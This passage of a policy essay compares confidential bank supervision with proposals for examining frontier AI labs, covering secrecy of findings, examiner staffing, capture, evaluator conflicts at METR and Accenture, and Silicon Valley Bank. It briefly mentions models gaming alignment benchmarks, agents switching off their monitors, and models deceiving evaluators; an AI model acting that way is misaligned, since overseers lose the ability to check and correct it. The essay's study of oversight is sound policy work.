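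Security is a good reason for secrecy, but usually a temporary one. A description of a flaw in a lab's monitoring would help a thief, and might also help a misbehaving model, since models learn from public text. Once the lab has fixed the flaw, the description is much less dangerous. Software security researchers therefore tell the manufacturer first and publish later, often after a fixed deadline. Without a deadline, a lab could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

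Short-sighted management is a greater worry at labs than at banks. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a lab's training has only taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. If a lab knew that a particular score would appear in a public report every quarter, it would have one more reason to train for that score. Goldstein and Sapra's advice to bank supervisors, to keep the test secret and publish the findings, would help here too.

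Cotra's complaint about the measurements is also relevant to the Philadelphia model, in which inaccurate measurement favours publication. AI overseers measure risk much less accurately than bank examiners do. The model concerns capital requirements, so it is only weak evidence about AI. But there is reason to expect something similar, because a confidential examiner might use a faulty method for years before anyone outside noticed.

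Publication has two further advantages at AI labs. First, only a few companies build frontier systems, and they build them in similar ways, so a flaw at one may well exist at the others. Examiners could pass a warning between labs in confidence, but university researchers and smaller developers would not hear it. The second advantage concerns consent. Depositors choose their bank, can leave it, and are usually insured, whereas people whom a dangerous model might harm never chose the risk and cannot opt out of it. If the findings are secret, officials and the company decide how much risk these people should bear. Publishing the findings would let them argue about the risk as voters, though it would not give each of them a veto.

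### A worked example

The share of problems fixed equals the share the overseer finds times the share of those that the lab fixes. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a lab has 100 safety problems and lets in an evaluator who has no power to order changes. If the findings are secret, staff speak freely and the evaluator finds 80 problems. Nobody outside is watching, so the lab fixes only half of them, or 40. If the findings are public, staff are more guarded and the evaluator finds only 60. But the lab is embarrassed and fixes three quarters of them, or 45, which is five more than it fixes when the findings are secret.

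Suppose the overseer can order repairs. The lab then fixes 80 per cent of secret findings because it has to, and publicity can raise this only to 90 per cent. Secrecy now gets more problems fixed, 64 compared with 54. If the overseer can also demand records and question staff under oath, it depends less on their goodwill. If it then finds 75 problems instead of 60 when it publishes, publication again gets more fixed, about 68 compared with 64.

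| Overseer's powers | Secret: found × fixed | Published: found × fixed | More problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% × 50% = 40% | 60% × 75% = 45% | Published |
| Can order repairs | 80% × 80% = 64% | 60% × 90% = 54% | Secret |
| Can order repairs and compel answers | 80% × 80% = 64% | 75% × 90% = 67.5% | Published |

Publishing findings gets more problems fixed than keeping them secret if it raises the share of findings fixed by a larger factor than it lowers the number of problems found. When the examiner had no powers, publication raised the share fixed by a factor of 1.5, while secrecy raised the number found by a factor of 1.33. Secrecy would have led to more repairs if the lab had fixed fewer than two thirds of the published findings.

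Legal powers can therefore favor either secrecy or publication, depending on the power. An examiner who can order repairs has less need for publicity, and one who can compel answers has less need for secrecy. Bank examiners have both powers, so the usual argument that examiners need secrecy to learn anything is weaker than it sounds. The voluntary evaluators now inside AI labs have neither, and publicity is one of the few ways they can put pressure on the labs.

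Counting all problems equally can hide how many of the most serious ones get fixed. Suppose 10 of the 100 problems are severe enough to cause a disaster, and staff are most reluctant to discuss these in front of the public, as Prescott's argument implies. With no legal powers, an evaluator who keeps findings secret might find eight of the severe problems and get four fixed, while one who publishes might find three and get two fixed. Publication would still get more problems fixed in total, 45 compared with 40, but secrecy would get twice as many of the severe ones fixed.

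Nobody has measured any of these rates at an AI lab. The 1989 evidence suggests that publicity increases pressure on firms and overseers, but the ranking depends on how much candour is lost, and that figure is a guess.

### When a lab has shareholders

Secrecy becomes harder to defend once a lab sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in late 2026. US securities law typically requires companies to disclose information that matters to investors, but bank examinations are an exception. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) reports that the 18 large banks below the top eight had 221 supervisory findings outstanding in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier, and that about half of these banks lacked a satisfactory rating, though investors could not see which ones.

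Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, suggested requiring large banks to disclose significant findings and letting management add its own explanation, according to ABA Banking Journal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) similarly proposes publishing parts of the ratings, partly so that outsiders can judge whether examinations are prompt and thorough. An earlier post on the same blog, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank if they had known more about its investments and uninsured deposits. That is possible, but the bank's public accounts showed large losses on its bonds months before it failed, and most investors did not act on them.

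If Congress created confidential examination for AI labs, it would have to decide whether to extend the banks' exception to them. Without the exception, a listed lab might have to tell investors about a serious finding, which could make it less frank with its examiners. With it, the finding would stay secret, but the facts behind it might not. Suppose examiners tell a lab that its monitoring misses half of its AI agents. Even if the lab were forbidden to reveal what the examiners said, it could still break the law by assuring investors that its monitoring was comprehensive. The finding would also be inside information, so executives who knew of it could not lawfully trade on it.

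Investors' rights are still a poor substitute for the public's. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose at most the company's value, so their expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of what they own. Many would reasonably ignore it. But the total expected damage is $10 billion a year. A rule that covers only what matters to investors could therefore omit the risks that matter most to everyone else.

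### What can outsiders infer from a secret result?

If the authority says only that "examiners inspected this lab," outsiders learn nothing about the findings, because it would say the same about a safe lab and a dangerous one. The statement can still justify some trust if people have reason to believe that the authority gets problems fixed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one lab in five has a serious flaw and that examiners find 70 per cent of such flaws. If the authority gets 90 per cent of the flaws it finds fixed, the chance that an examined lab still has one falls from 20 per cent to about 7. If the authority is timid and gets only 20 per cent fixed, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent. Outsiders hear the same statement in both cases. They can have no more reason to trust the lab than to trust the authority, and secrecy removes much of the evidence they would need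 to judge the authority.

Published findings are more useful than secret ones because they show the public which labs to worry about, although a vigilant authority that keeps its findings secret may make labs just as safe on average. When examiners publish a clean report on a lab, the chance that it has a serious flaw is about 7 per cent. When they publish a flaw, people can stay wary until the lab has fixed it.

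Depositors' behaviour is some evidence that people use such information sensibly. Kleymenova and Tomy found that deposits returned to banks in the years after their published orders ended. Customers had lost trust in these banks when the orders were published, and the public end of the orders seems to have helped restore it. Secret findings would not have damaged that trust, but depositors would have had no more reason to trust a bank that had fixed its problems than one that had not.

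Bank stress tests suggest that trust also depends on what an overseer promises to do. The Federal Reserve published results for individual banks in 2009, and investors generally believed them. Goldstein and Sapra attribute much of this to supervisors having announced beforehand what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. European supervisors published results in 2010 but did not gain the same credibility. In 2020, the Federal Reserve planned not to publish individual banks' results from its pandemic analysis. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti warned in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would damage the credibility of the entire testing programme.

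An authority for AI labs could make a similar promise even if it kept its reports secret, by announcing that no lab may release a model while a serious finding remains open. If people believed the promise, they could infer from each release that the examiners had found nothing serious or that the lab had fixed any serious problems they found. But they would also take the first unexplained delay as a strong sign that a serious finding remained open, as would the lab's competitors and investors. The authority therefore could not keep its findings entirely secret unless they had no visible consequences, in which case the public would have little reason to trust it.

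## Would the examiners be skilled and independent enough?

An AI authority would start with too few skilled examiners, because most people who know how to examine a frontier lab work for the labs or for a few small private groups. Independence is also a problem for both supervisory examination and public audits. Examiners can come to side with the firms they see every day, and private auditors often rely on business from the firms they audit.

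### Staff, pay and training

Banking agencies have a large, trained workforce. The OCC alone had about 3,500 employees in 2024, most of them examiners, though it has since been losing staff. Recruits spend roughly four years learning on real examinations before they earn a commission, which qualifies them to lead an examination. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American financial examiner earned $90,400 in May 2024.

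The organisations that evaluate frontier AI are far smaller.

| Organisation | Size | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | About 3,500 staff in 2024 | Its own scale, outside the ordinary civil service |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute | Ordinary federal salaries, which stopped at $195,200 in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 |
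| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and administrators | EU civil service scales |
| METR | About 35 staff in August 2026 | Up to $503,000 |

METR cannot fill its jobs, even though its top salary is more than two and a half times the federal maximum. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarises the Business Insider report that METR's figures come from. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it would ideally be many times larger and could already raise the money it needed, but could not find the people. A METR researcher said the shortage limited how many questions it could study, especially about how models reason internally.

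METR's accounts support Barnes's claim about money. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay 140 people its top salary for a year. It advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top labs, but it has no shares to offer. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that more lab employees might join if governments set up a clear system of regulation.

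An AI authority would need few people. Anthropic has six METR staff on its premises. Teams of that size at six frontier labs would require 36 people, which is more than METR employed in August. If each lab got the 15 to 20 people that the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banking groups in 2014, the total would be 90 to 120. Even at METR's top salary, 120 people would cost about $60 million a year. Governments can afford that, so the difficulty is finding 120 people who can do the work.

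State legislation may soon increase the demand for auditors. A Massachusetts bill would require annual audits of labs' compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress drafting a federal bill, wants government to do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors, although most supporters of private auditing assume that government would be too slow and too political.

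Training could take longer than hiring. Apprentice bank examiners can learn on small banks, but an AI authority's recruits would have no small frontier labs to learn on. They would have to practise on less advanced developers, records of past incidents, or models in which instructors had deliberately planted flaws.

### Secondment, fees and AI tools

Secondment, in which an employer lends out its staff, would be the quickest way to get experienced people into a new authority. METR already does something similar. It gives technical help to the EU AI Office under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income, and it works with the UK's AI Security Institute, which is also one of its funders. But lending an expert to a government would leave METR with one fewer. Labs have many more experts to lend, but an examiner on loan from OpenAI would see Anthropic's secrets and then go back to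 OpenAI, so secondees from labs would be safer as teachers than as examiners.

To compete for staff, an AI authority would need to charge the labs fees and set its own salaries. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and in 1989 Congress let the banking agencies set their own salaries so that they could compete for staff. Compulsory fees are also less corrupting than an auditor's fee, because a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot stop paying. But a bank can sometimes change regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC in 2007 for the more lenient Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees. Under a single national authority, an AI lab could not change regulators unless it moved abroad.

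AI tools could help a small team get through the enormous volume of material at a lab, but they are much less useful for deciding what to look for. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest tests of publicly available models. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while they kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check.

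An examiner's work includes both kinds of task. A model could do most of the work of searching a million logs for runs in which an agent switched off its monitor, because the results are easy to check. Judging whether a lab's safety argument has a flaw is closer to the tasks on which models did badly. Models are improving fast, so this weakness may not last. Even then, the best tools would come from the companies being examined, and an examiner who used a lab's model to look for deception by that same model would need another way to check the answer.

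### How examiners come to side with banks

Regulatory capture, in which examiners come to favor the industry they oversee, rarely involves bribes. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), James Kwak argued that regulators adopt an industry's views partly because they identify with its people, look up to them and mix with them socially. An examiner stationed at a bank spends more time with its managers than with the public, and many examiners expect to work in banking later. They also rely on the bank's staff every day to explain where things are, because they cannot read everything themselves.

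Some of this leniency can be measured at banks where state and federal examiners take turns. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings the two groups gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners later reversed some of those downgrades. Banks reported worse loan quality and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government bail-out money.

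Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. They attributed the leniency to the greater weight state examiners gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their having fewer resources. Examiners of AI labs could be lenient for similarly honest reasons. If a government believes its prosperity or military position depends on a few labs, its examiners may hesitate to slow one down. Cooling-off periods would not help, because the hesitation would not come from the examiners' career plans.

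The evidence on careers is more mixed than critics of the "revolving door" between regulators and industry suggest. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of federal and state banking regulators from a large collection of public CVs. Regulators moved to the private sector more often when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues think a better explanation is that banks want people who understand demanding rules. If so, regulators have a motive to make the rules complicated, but not to go easy on banks.

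Their test is indirect because it compares flows of workers across states and cannot connect an individual examiner's decisions to a later job. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) made that connection for American patent examiners, whose decisions are public, and found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Nobody outside the banking agencies could repeat that study for bank examiners, because their decisions are confidential.

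Lucca and colleagues also found that regulators left for private jobs mainly during booms, and that the best-educated ones stayed for the shortest time. AI is booming now, so an authority would probably lose its best examiners most quickly when labs were growing fastest, even if no examiner had favoured a lab.

### Inside the New York Fed

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had failed to act on the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and described an organisation that valued consensus so highly that people were afraid to speak up. Supervisors deferred to the banks, partly because they thought they needed the banks' goodwill to get information. One employee told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture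 set in."

Examiners had the legal power to demand almost anything, so the belief that they need goodwill suggests that this power protects them less than it appears to on paper. An examiner who has to ask the same managers for help next week may prefer not to use that power.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and fired her when she refused, in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on them in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor described a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The Fed team questioned Goldman about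 it, but a colleague assured the bank that the questions were not necessarily criticism.

The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit because the guidance she had accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation, so the ruling did not settle whether she was right about Goldman. Her recordings cover one team over a few months, and she chose what to record, but they still reveal more than the public normally sees. Beim wrote his report for internal use, and Segarra made her recordings without authorisation. Confidential supervision would not ordinarily have made either account public, so it is hard to say how common the behaviour is.

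Confidentiality can also make what examiners know valuable to the firms that later hire them. In 2014 Goldman employed a former New York Fed examiner who obtained confidential supervisory information from an old colleague. Both men pleaded guilty to stealing government property. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. Information about a rival's training methods could be worth far more than those sums to an AI lab.

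### What happens when firms choose their own auditors

Private auditors have a simpler reason to please the firm, because the firm can hire someone else. The best evidence that this matters, and that governments can do something about it, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

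Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, which is known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The technicians made similar checks at plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions in both groups.

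The old system was largely a sham. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 per cent did. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so incompetence alone does not explain the false reports.

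Emissions at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate information. The audits therefore worked partly because a public authority could act on what they found.

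Duflo and colleagues introduced all these changes together, so it is unclear how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. It is also easier to back-check dust measurements than assessments of AI risk. In Gujarat, technicians could show that an auditor's number was wrong, but an AI evaluator who wanted to please a lab could usually do so without reporting a false number.

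### Who chooses and pays the evaluators at AI labs

By the standards of the Gujarat experiment, the arrangements at AI labs are closer to the old system than to the new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Donors, though labs provide free use of models | Anthropic |
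| Who repeats the work | No independent team | Independent technicians | No independent team | No independent team |

Accenture has the plainest conflict of interest. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators led by Faculty, the consultancy's specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies have a joint business group that sells AI services to regulated industries and the public sector, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings*.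 A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

Anthropic replied that money for evaluators should come from a shared pool or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. In October it added that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture might pass that test on a narrow reading. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even Anthropic's whole billion would be only about 0.3 per cent of revenue a year. But the $52 million that Enron paid Arthur Andersen in 2000 was also less than 1 per cent of that firm's revenue. Anthropic's money will matter a great deal to Faculty, as Enron's did to the partners who handled its account.

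According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but a possible later sale still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire's owners do not all have the same interests.

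METR's critics mostly object to its social ties and its donors. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That timing answers the complaint about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

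Gyges makes the fullest case against METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with ties like these. Gyges also objects that METR gets free use of labs' models, which is worth a lot of money, and that it has an indirect link to Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

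METR has tightened its funding rules. An earlier policy, which Barnes described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed some donations from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers. METR now refuses donations made by any frontier lab employee or at an employee's direction. It names many of its funders, including foundations such as Pew and Packard, and promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict it cannot remove.

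The criticism of METR's social ties is fair, because disclosing a friendship doesn't remove its influence. The argument about donors is weaker. A donor with Anthropic shares gains when Anthropic does well, but that would affect METR's findings only if METR guessed what the donor wanted and changed them to suit. The concern about funding extends beyond METR, though. Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in alongside METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose next wave of money depends on AI companies' stock market listings, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If much of the money for checking labs comes from the labs' success, evaluators will have the least money when labs are doing badly, which is when labs may be most tempted to cut corners on safety.

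### Rotation, cooling-off and assignment

Bank supervisors have several defences against capture, and Wills recommends borrowing many of them for AI. These defences include moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job at a firm they supervised, comparing several firms on the same issue, and appointing someone to argue against the team's view. Federal law already bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the agency.

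Rotation takes up examiners' time, because each new examiner has to learn how the lab works. If that takes six months, an examiner who moves every year spends half of each posting learning, while one who moves every five years spends a tenth. But five years is a long time in AI, and Beim's interviewee saw capture within three weeks. Replacing a third of each team every year would bring in new people while keeping most of the team's knowledge.

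Cooling-off periods could make the shortage of experts worse, since researchers might not join an authority if doing so rules out the best-paid jobs afterwards. The authority could pay people while they wait. If a fifth of a 120-person staff left every year and each received a year's pay at METR's top rate, this would cost about $12 million a year. Cooling-off periods should also apply to private evaluators, who can now go straight from assessing a lab to working for it unless their contract forbids it. Anyone who arrives from a lab should also have to sell their shares in it.

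Rotation and cooling-off periods still let the lab choose who checks it, a problem that assignment by a third party would address. All the frontier labs could pay into one fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators from an approved list. With only a few qualified groups, a lottery would offer little variety, and some groups would have conflicts with particular labs, but even a short list would take the choice away from the lab. The independent body could also assign a government team to one lab and a private team to another, then swap them to see whether one kind was more lenient, much as the alternating bank examiners made it possible to compare regulators.

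The lottery should decide who checks a lab, but the examiners it picks should decide what to look at. In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, but average pollution hardly fell. Inspectors had already been using their own judgment to concentrate on the plants they suspected of the worst violations, so many of the extra visits went to plants where there was little to gain.

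Back-checks are harder to copy, but not impossible. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, or read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. The independent body could also ask a few trusted people at a lab to plant harmless flaws in its monitoring and see whether the evaluators reported them. If an unduly favourable report would bring an evaluator $1 million in future business, and a second team had a one in five chance of exposing it, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter it. Losing a place on the approved list could easily cost that much, but the threat would work only if the independent body was willing to remove one of the few groups able to do the work.

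## What can examiners and auditors do when they find a danger?

A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop a dangerous activity, limit its growth or remove its managers. An evaluator inside an AI lab can only report the danger to the lab, publish what its contract allows, or resign. But bank supervisors do not always use their powers in time, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed.

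### From private criticism to closure

If a bank does not fix a private finding, its supervisors can lower its rating and eventually issue orders and fines. Before issuing a formal order, they may negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank's directors promise to fix specific problems. Since 1966, supervisors have also been able to remove officials who broke the law or whose unsafe conduct had certain harmful consequences. Tarullo notes that banks deal with supervisors' complaints most diligently when they need quick approval for a merger.

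Supervisors sometimes put off using these powers. In the 1980s they kept insolvent thrifts open while losses grew. The economist Edward Kane argued that they had a reason to wait, because closing a thrift would have made them look as if they had failed. After the thrift crisis, Congress reduced supervisors' discretion by creating prompt corrective action. Under this system, the agencies sort banks into categories by capital. When a bank falls into a lower category, its supervisor must take some measures and may take others.

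| Step | Bank supervisor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Private criticism | Issues a finding that the bank must address | Reports to the lab |
| Judgment | Lowers a confidential rating, which restricts expansion | Publishes a conclusion, subject to the contract |
| Agreed repairs | Negotiates a memorandum with the board | Recommends changes |
| Limits on the business | Orders the bank to stop an activity or slow its growth | No power |
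| Action against managers | Fines or removes them | No power |
| Last resort | Ends deposit insurance or closes the bank, depending on the agency | Resigns and, if allowed, explains why |

### Is an evaluator more than a compliance department?

In September 2026 CNBC asked Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, about Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, Hill said the evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Anthropic could set up such a department without the government's help.

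Comparing evaluators to compliance staff understates evaluators' power in one way, because compliance staff cannot normally publish criticism of their employer. But it may also overstate their power, because some companies let compliance staff block a product, whereas no evaluator can block a model. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the cybersecurity company XBOW and tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto. They can make sure that a lab knows about a risk before it releases a model, but the lab decides whether to release it.

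The main reply to Hill is that publication reaches people who do have power over a lab. A board can dismiss the chief executive, investors can withhold money, and customers can leave. Lawmakers can change the law, and Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. A lab that expects public criticism may also fix the problem before publication, as Anthropic did with parts of its 2025 sabotage report.

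But none of these people has to act, and a compulsory audit only requires a lab to let the auditor in. Labs sometimes stop voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it paused some of its training around the start of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But Anthropic decided what to pause, and no outsider could have ordered it to pause more. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNBC that the test of an audit is whether an unfavourable finding has consequences, and she calls an audit without them "audit washing".

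Hill's strongest argument is that if AI leaders really believe their own warnings that their technology could destroy society, they need an independent overseer who can shut it down. Ziegler's team has not seen the mixture of concealment and unprecedented ability that people fear, which is some evidence against those warnings. But the power to stop a model has to exist before anyone sees that mixture. Hill also said that bank supervision is far from perfect, and that supervisors need both powers and legal standards that limit them.

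### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital poured into its customers' accounts, and it put much of the money into long-dated, government-backed bonds. The bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6 per cent.

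SVB could leave most of these losses out of its reported capital unless it sold the bonds. It would have to sell them if enough depositors withdrew their money, and they had good reason to do so at the first sign of trouble. According to Tarullo, 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry.

The timeline below comes mainly from the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review and the chapters that follow it.

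| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, delaying it for SVB by at least three years |
| February 2021 | SVB passes $100 billion and moves to the Federal Reserve's large-bank programme |
| May 2021 | Examiners rate the bank 2 overall and 1, the best grade, for liquidity |
| November 2021 | A new, larger team issues six findings on liquidity |
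| May 2022 | Examiners issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | SVB starts to fail its own liquidity stress tests |
| August 2022 | Examiners lower the overall and management ratings to 3, the first downgrade since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding on how SVB models interest rate risk |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's Board and name SVB as an example of a large firm with serious risks |
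| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and tries to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's banking regulator closes SVB |

Examiners had found many of SVB's weaknesses, but the response to their findings was inadequate. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

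In autumn 2021 the new team considered rating SVB's governance "Deficient-1", the second-lowest of four grades. Supervisors decided they lacked enough support for that rating, because colleagues had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. They gave SVB's governance that grade in August 2022. Under Federal Reserve rules, the grade created a presumption that informal enforcement would follow, so supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding.

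Drafting the memorandum of understanding took more than seven months. Officials in San Francisco, two groups of staff in Washington and the California regulator (DFPI) all gave input, and they also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. The first provision would have directed the parent company's directors to use its resources to support the bank. DFPI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) is dated 10 March 2023 and was still a draft on the day the bank closed.

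### Why did supervisors not stop it?

Weak rules are part of the explanation. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily saleable assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023, and it would have had to address the shortfall. The old capital rules would have helped less. Tarullo reports that SVB's equity was $15 billion on paper and minus $3 billion at market prices. The old rules would have lowered its reported capital by only $1.9 billion, about a tenth of that $18 billion gap.

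Tarullo notes that experts still disagree about whether the rules should have been stricter. He cites *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, 2025), whose title blames regulation. But supervisors also failed to enforce a rule that did apply. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress test, and it did not. The Federal Reserve's review says this breach should have led to an urgent finding. Supervisors instead called the shortfall "operational", as the bank's managers did.

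Slow escalation is hard to separate from a culture of consensus. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to set SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington, who also graded San Francisco's work and rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach to SVB "too deliberative". Staff told the reviewers that, since about 2018, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

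The Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that supervisors had identified problems long before they lowered the ratings (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). But it was more critical of the supervisory staff, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and did not blame a less assertive culture. Both reviews therefore found that supervisors acted late, but they differ on how far the supervisors' leaders were responsible. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, wanted supervisors to feel able to "act in the face of uncertainty", according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

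A fourth explanation is that examiners focused too much on process. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting. Tarullo, who usually has less sympathy for the banks' complaints, agrees that examiners concentrated on how SVB managed its liquidity and neglected how little it had.

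The list of SVB's 31 open findings supports this. Judging by their titles, 13 concerned computer systems or data, six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rates. The seven on liquidity and interest rates were about plans, limits, models and oversight, and none appears to have required SVB to hold more cash or fewer long-dated bonds. Even a finding that required "immediate attention" to security vulnerabilities had been open for 33 months.

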